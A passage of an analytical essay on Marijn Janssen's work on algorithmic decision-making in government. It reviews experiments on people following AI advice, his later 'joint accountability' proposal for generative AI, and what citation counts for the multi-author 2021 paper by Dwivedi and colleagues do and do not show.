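The evidence that rules work better than machine learning is also weak. The gap was 1.15 decisions out of 30, and the researchers report no separate test of it. Given their published variances, the gap would need to be about 1.24 to be statistically significant after a standard correction for comparing three conditions. Even that figure assumes 180 separate participants, and the paper doesn't make clear whether there were that many. Experience made a larger difference, but it meant having applied for a permit, which is different from having spent years deciding on applications.

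The researchers suggest having more than one person check such decisions. A second person would probably catch some errors, but each might rely on the other, which would add to the problem of many hands.

In the experiments reported in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) gave Dutch participants advice that conflicted with other evidence. Neither the citizens in the first two experiments nor the 1,345 civil servants in the third followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert. This suggests that people don't defer to algorithms more than to experts, but they may still defer too much to both. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch tax authority, which may have made them unusually wary of algorithms.

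Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, had 200 people judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants could change their first answer after seeing the AI's advice, and 102 of them also saw which features of the car had influenced the advice. The model was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its inputs so that half the advice was wrong. On average, participants corrected 0.6 wrong answers and abandoned one right answer, so the advice made them slightly less accurate.

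People who found the system more transparent followed more good advice and more bad advice, by almost the same amount (estimated effects of 0.174 and 0.173). Matschak and colleagues found that perceived transparency was directly associated with following less of the bad advice. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a greater readiness to hold it responsible for the result, and both of these were associated with following more of the bad advice. Janssen describes responsibility becoming diluted between organisations, and something similar seems to happen here between one person and a program.

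The study does not show that explanations do harm. The researchers randomly assigned only who saw explanations, and participants who saw them did not clearly take more bad advice than the others. Trust and responsibility were measured afterwards, so some people may have reported trusting the AI because they had just followed it. Car prices are also a low-stakes subject. Still, both experiments give governments good reason not to rely on explanations alone to guard against error. People harmed by a decision may make better use of an explanation, because they have a strong motive to look for the mistake.

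### From clear duties to joint accountability

Janssen developed the agenda in several later papers. In *Data governance* (2020), Janssen, Brous and colleagues turned his concern with data provenance into a framework of 13 design principles, first for one organisation and then for a network. The framework includes stewards for data and algorithms, system-wide controls, and controlled access for outsiders who want to scrutinise the system. This gives the fifth remedy some of the content it lacked in 2019.

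By 2022 Janssen had become more doubtful about explanation as a remedy. De Bruijn and colleagues, including Janssen, argue that on politically charged, high-stakes subjects, people who distrust a decision will also distrust the explanation. They recommend that officials justify the decision itself, whatever the algorithm advised, and that affected groups help choose what the algorithm considers. They also suggest running competing algorithms, built separately on different data, and having a person decide when the results differ.

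The larger change came with language models. In *Responsible governance of generative AI*, Janssen (2025) treats generative AI and the organisation using it as a complex adaptive system, in which people, programs and institutions react to one another and produce results that nobody planned. No single party can control such a system, so he proposes guiding it with seven simple principles, including public values as the starting point, data provenance, several lines of defence and learning from mistakes.

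In 2019 Janssen wanted clearly defined responsibilities, but in 2025 he writes that the boundaries between them cannot be clear and may shift. He proposes "joint accountability", in which the user organisation, the developer and the software company answer to one another for the outcome. He also relies less on compliance, noting that a Dutch benefits agency followed the letter of the law when it refused people money, yet the public still found the result unfair. He says organisations should keep track of what society expects instead of embedding universal values once. They should also reduce complexity before they try to govern it, and be prepared not to use AI at all.

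Janssen overstates part of his case for giving up control. He describes generative AI as learning from its users, but the weights of a deployed language model usually stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. An organisation can often test a version, record which one it used and delay an update. The surroundings still change, but the organisation has more control than he implies.

Joint accountability could also recreate the dilution of responsibility it is meant to fix, since every partner can wait for another to act. Janssen recognises this danger, and one of his principles is to make a particular person responsible for each public value, so that someone has a reason to object and can argue for stopping a project. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that responsibilities cannot be clear, but it makes the proposal much better. In the sensor example, the companies would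 assess the risks together before launch, and one named person would answer for the accuracy of the data. Janssen does not report any organisation that has tried this, so it is unknown whether the partners would still cooperate after a costly failure.

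## What the paper's citation count shows

On 1 May 2026, the University of Bedfordshire's research portal showed 3,411 Scopus citations for the paper by Dwivedi and colleagues. Scopus counts each citing publication once, whether it discusses the paper for ten pages or only names it in a group of five references.

The total has probably grown a good deal since. An earlier opinion paper in the same journal, *Artificial intelligence for decision making in the era of Big Data* by Duan, Edwards and Dwivedi (2019), gained 210 Scopus citations between 1 May and 25 August 2026, a rise of almost 10%. If the 2021 paper's count grew at the same rate, it had about 3,700 citations by late August.

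Other portals gave lower figures that spring. King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals in Saudi Arabia showed 3,348 Scopus citations for the paper on 14 April. Aston University showed 2,909 on 17 March, using SciVal, an Elsevier analysis tool that uses Scopus data. Four weeks of new citations can't explain the gap of 439, because the Scopus figure rose by fewer than four a day between 14 April and 1 May. The use of SciVal probably doesn't explain much of it either, because the SciVal and Scopus figures for the paper by Duan and colleagues were close on consecutive days in March, at 1,921 and 1,969. Aston's portal was most likely showing an old number.

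Independent databases also give different totals because they count citations from different sources. Scopus and Web of Science each index their own selection of journals, conference proceedings and books. Crossref, an organisation that registers publications, counts references in the lists that publishers send it. Google Scholar searches the web and includes theses and preprints, so its totals are usually the highest. Every database must match each reference to the right paper, which is harder when half the references give its year as 2019 and half as 2021.

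Some citation figures are wrong. In May 2025, Gdańsk University of Technology's portal showed 236 citations in Scopus, 236 in Crossref and none in Web of Science for the data-governance paper by Janssen and colleagues. The zero almost certainly means that the portal failed to fetch the number, since Web of Science is very unlikely to have missed every citation.

### What a citation can mean

Scopus adds one to the 2021 paper's citation count for each later work that cites it, whatever the reason. One author may use something in the paper, for example by sorting interview answers into its seven kinds of challenge. Another may agree with it, perhaps with Medaglia's warning that algorithms can absorb the prejudices in past decisions. A critic might cite it to reject the claim that machine learning is robust enough for bail hearings. Someone else may cite it to support a familiar statement, such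 as that AI will affect many industries, without relying on anything particular in the paper.

The paper is of little use for the first purpose, since it contains hardly any new data, but very useful for the last. Dwivedi and colleagues list 17 works on healthcare in one row of their literature table, and a writer can cite their paper instead of all 17. They also repeat other people's forecasts, including one from the World Economic Forum that AI would help create 133 million jobs by 2022. A writer who cites Dwivedi for that number credits him with a forecast he only repeated. General references therefore probably make up a large share of the total, though the citation count alone can't confirm this.

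A citation is hard to interpret even when the citing author says they agree with the paper. Its contributors disagree about whether AI destroys jobs, so two writers with opposite views on that question can both cite it in support.

A high citation count also doesn't show that any government acted on the paper. *Real impact* (Dwivedi, Jeyaraj and colleagues, 2024), an editorial Janssen also signed, lists policy and practice impacts separately from citation counts among the measures researchers use to show their influence.

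### An idea from another contributor

Madan and Ashok (2022), in *AI adoption and diffusion in public administration*, start with the difficulty of defining AI. They write that "Dwivedi et al. (2021, p. 24)" suggest an "institutional hybrid" approach, in which the definition depends on context and discipline. That idea comes from the section signed by Vassilis Galanos, not by Dwivedi or Janssen.

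Madan and Ashok agree with the idea and use it to justify choosing a definition that suits public administration. The definition comes from their own earlier work. When they draw on Janssen, they cite other papers he co-wrote. They cite Wang, Teo and Janssen for the point that researchers don't yet understand well how AI creates public value, and Gao and Janssen on how human knowledge, AI and data combine in government.

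Madan and Ashok's reference to Galanos's idea doesn't name him, but they followed the normal rules. On its first page, the journal asks readers to cite the paper under "Yogesh K. Dwivedi, et al." Madan and Ashok also gave a page number. APA style, which is common in management research, requires one for quotations but not for paraphrases, so many references to the paper don't identify the section they draw on.

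The reference suggested by Delft University of Technology's repository makes the confusion worse. It lists the first eight authors in order, skips the next four, including Galanos, then lists Janssen and ends with "More Authors". Anyone who copied it to cite the "institutional hybrid" would name Janssen but not Galanos, who proposed the idea.

Scopus adds the paper's full citation total to every author's record, so the same 3,411 citations count for Janssen and for each of the other 34 authors. A citation is evidence of interest in Janssen's argument only if the citing passage is about something in his section, such as the dilution of responsibility or compliance-by-design.

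Estimating how many citations meet that test would require reading the passage around each reference in a random sample of citing publications. A sample of ten would be far too small, because even if none of them used Janssen's argument, the true share could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, or almost 900 publications. If none of 100 used it, the upper limit would fall to about 3%, or roughly 100 publications. The example from Madan and Ashok shows that the total includes citations of other people's ideas, but a single article can't show how common they are.

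### How Janssen's other papers compare

The papers Janssen led have far lower counts. One, an experiment with colleagues on whether explanations help people catch an algorithm's mistakes, had 48 Scopus citations on 10 March 2026. The 2021 paper had about 71 times as many seven weeks later.

The comparison with Janssen and colleagues' data-governance paper is less reliable. The Gdańsk portal showed 233 Scopus citations for that paper in June 2024 and 236 in May 2025. The paper had been gaining nearly 60 citations a year, so an increase of only three in eleven months probably means the portal had stopped updating properly. The true figure for 2026 may be much higher.

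These counts are not low for research on digital government. Janssen's TU Delft staff page, *Prof.dr.ir. M.F.W.H.A. (Marijn) Janssen*, lists an award for one of the ten most cited papers in *Government Information Quarterly* in 2021. The count for "Artificial Intelligence (AI): Multidisciplinary perspectives" is the unusual one.

Janssen also co-wrote later papers in the same format. *So what if ChatGPT wrote it?* (Dwivedi, Kshetri and colleagues, 2023) brought together 43 contributions on ChatGPT. Fourteen of the 2021 paper's 35 authors took part, including Janssen. The contributors disagreed over whether to restrict ChatGPT or legislate on it, so readers again can't tell from a bare reference whose view the citing author means. *Metaverse beyond the hype* (Dwivedi, Hughes and colleagues, 2022), which Janssen also co-wrote, applied the format to shared virtual worlds and repeated the 2021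 paper's subtitle word for word.

The table divides each Scopus count by the number of authors, a rough version of what researchers call fractional counting.

| Paper | Authors | Scopus citations | Date of count | Citations per author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues on decision-making (2019) | 3 | 2,194 | 1 May 2026 | 731 |
| Dwivedi and colleagues on AI (online 2019) | 35 | 3,411 | 1 May 2026 | 97 |
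| Janssen and colleagues on data governance (2020) | 5 | 236 | 6 May 2025 | 47 |
| Janssen and colleagues on explanations (2020) | 5 | 48 | 10 March 2026 | 10 |
| Dwivedi and colleagues on the metaverse (2022) | 42 | 2,483 | 27 July 2026 | 59 |
| Dwivedi and colleagues on ChatGPT (2023) | 73 | 3,385 | 2 May 2026 | 46 |
| Dwivedi and colleagues on research impact (2024) | 90 | 85 | 25 June 2026 | 1 |

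The data-governance paper does as well per author as the ChatGPT paper, even though its citation count is a year older and probably out of date. Dividing citations equally is crude, because a lead author usually does more than someone who contributes three pages. But the usual method of giving every author the full total is cruder. It adds more than 9,000 citations to Janssen's record for his part in the papers on AI, the metaverse and ChatGPT.

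### Why the joint papers attract so many citations

Age explains little of the gap in citations. Janssen's experiment and data-governance paper came out in 2020, about a year after the 2021 paper went online. The ChatGPT paper is three and a half years younger than the 2021 paper but had almost caught up by May 2026. It gained about 1,080 citations a year, compared with 510 for the 2021 paper.

Timing probably matters more. Of the 73 publications on AI in public administration that Madan and Ashok reviewed, 85% had appeared since 2019, so the 2021 paper was available just when many researchers needed a recent work to cite when introducing the subject. The ChatGPT paper had the same advantage, because it came out less than four months after ChatGPT.

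The number of authors explains less of the citation count than it might seem to. A large group has more colleagues who may read the paper and more later articles in which to cite it. But if all 35 authors had cited the 2021 paper in ten later articles each, with no overlap, that would make 350 citations, about a tenth of the total. Another opinion paper in the same journal, by Duan and colleagues, has three authors and nearly two thirds as many citations. The editorial on research impact has 90 authors and 85 citations. It is newer, but the ChatGPT paper is only about a year and a half older than the editorial and has 40 times as many citations.

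The editorial also suggests that a famous lead author is not enough to make a paper highly cited. Cutter's undated biography, *Yogesh Dwivedi*, describes Dwivedi as the journal's editor-in-chief, the author of more than 600 articles and one of the world's most highly cited researchers in 2020, 2021 and 2022. His name must help people find a paper, but he was also the lead author of Dwivedi, Hughes and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence (AI) futures*, a nine-author editorial on research links between India and Britain that had only 17 Scopus citations in April 2026.

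Broad, review-like papers seem to attract more citations when their subject is popular. The two papers that Janssen led in 2020 are comparable in that each has five authors. The data-governance paper, which reviews a field and proposes a framework, had about five times as many citations as the experiment, which tested one question with new data. The papers appeared in different journals, so the format may not account for the whole difference. But the pattern fits the literature that Madan and Ashok surveyed, where 58% of the publications were conceptual papers or literature reviews and only 10% were quantitative studies. Most authors in such a field have to introduce AI and its problems, and can cite a review when they do, but few have results to compare with an experiment.

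All these papers are linked to Janssen or Dwivedi, and seven or eight papers are too few to show how much each cause contributes. They do show that a paper can collect thousands of citations before there is much evidence to use. The metaverse paper had 2,483 by July 2026, although its authors wrote in 2022 that the technology to build such worlds at scale did not yet exist.
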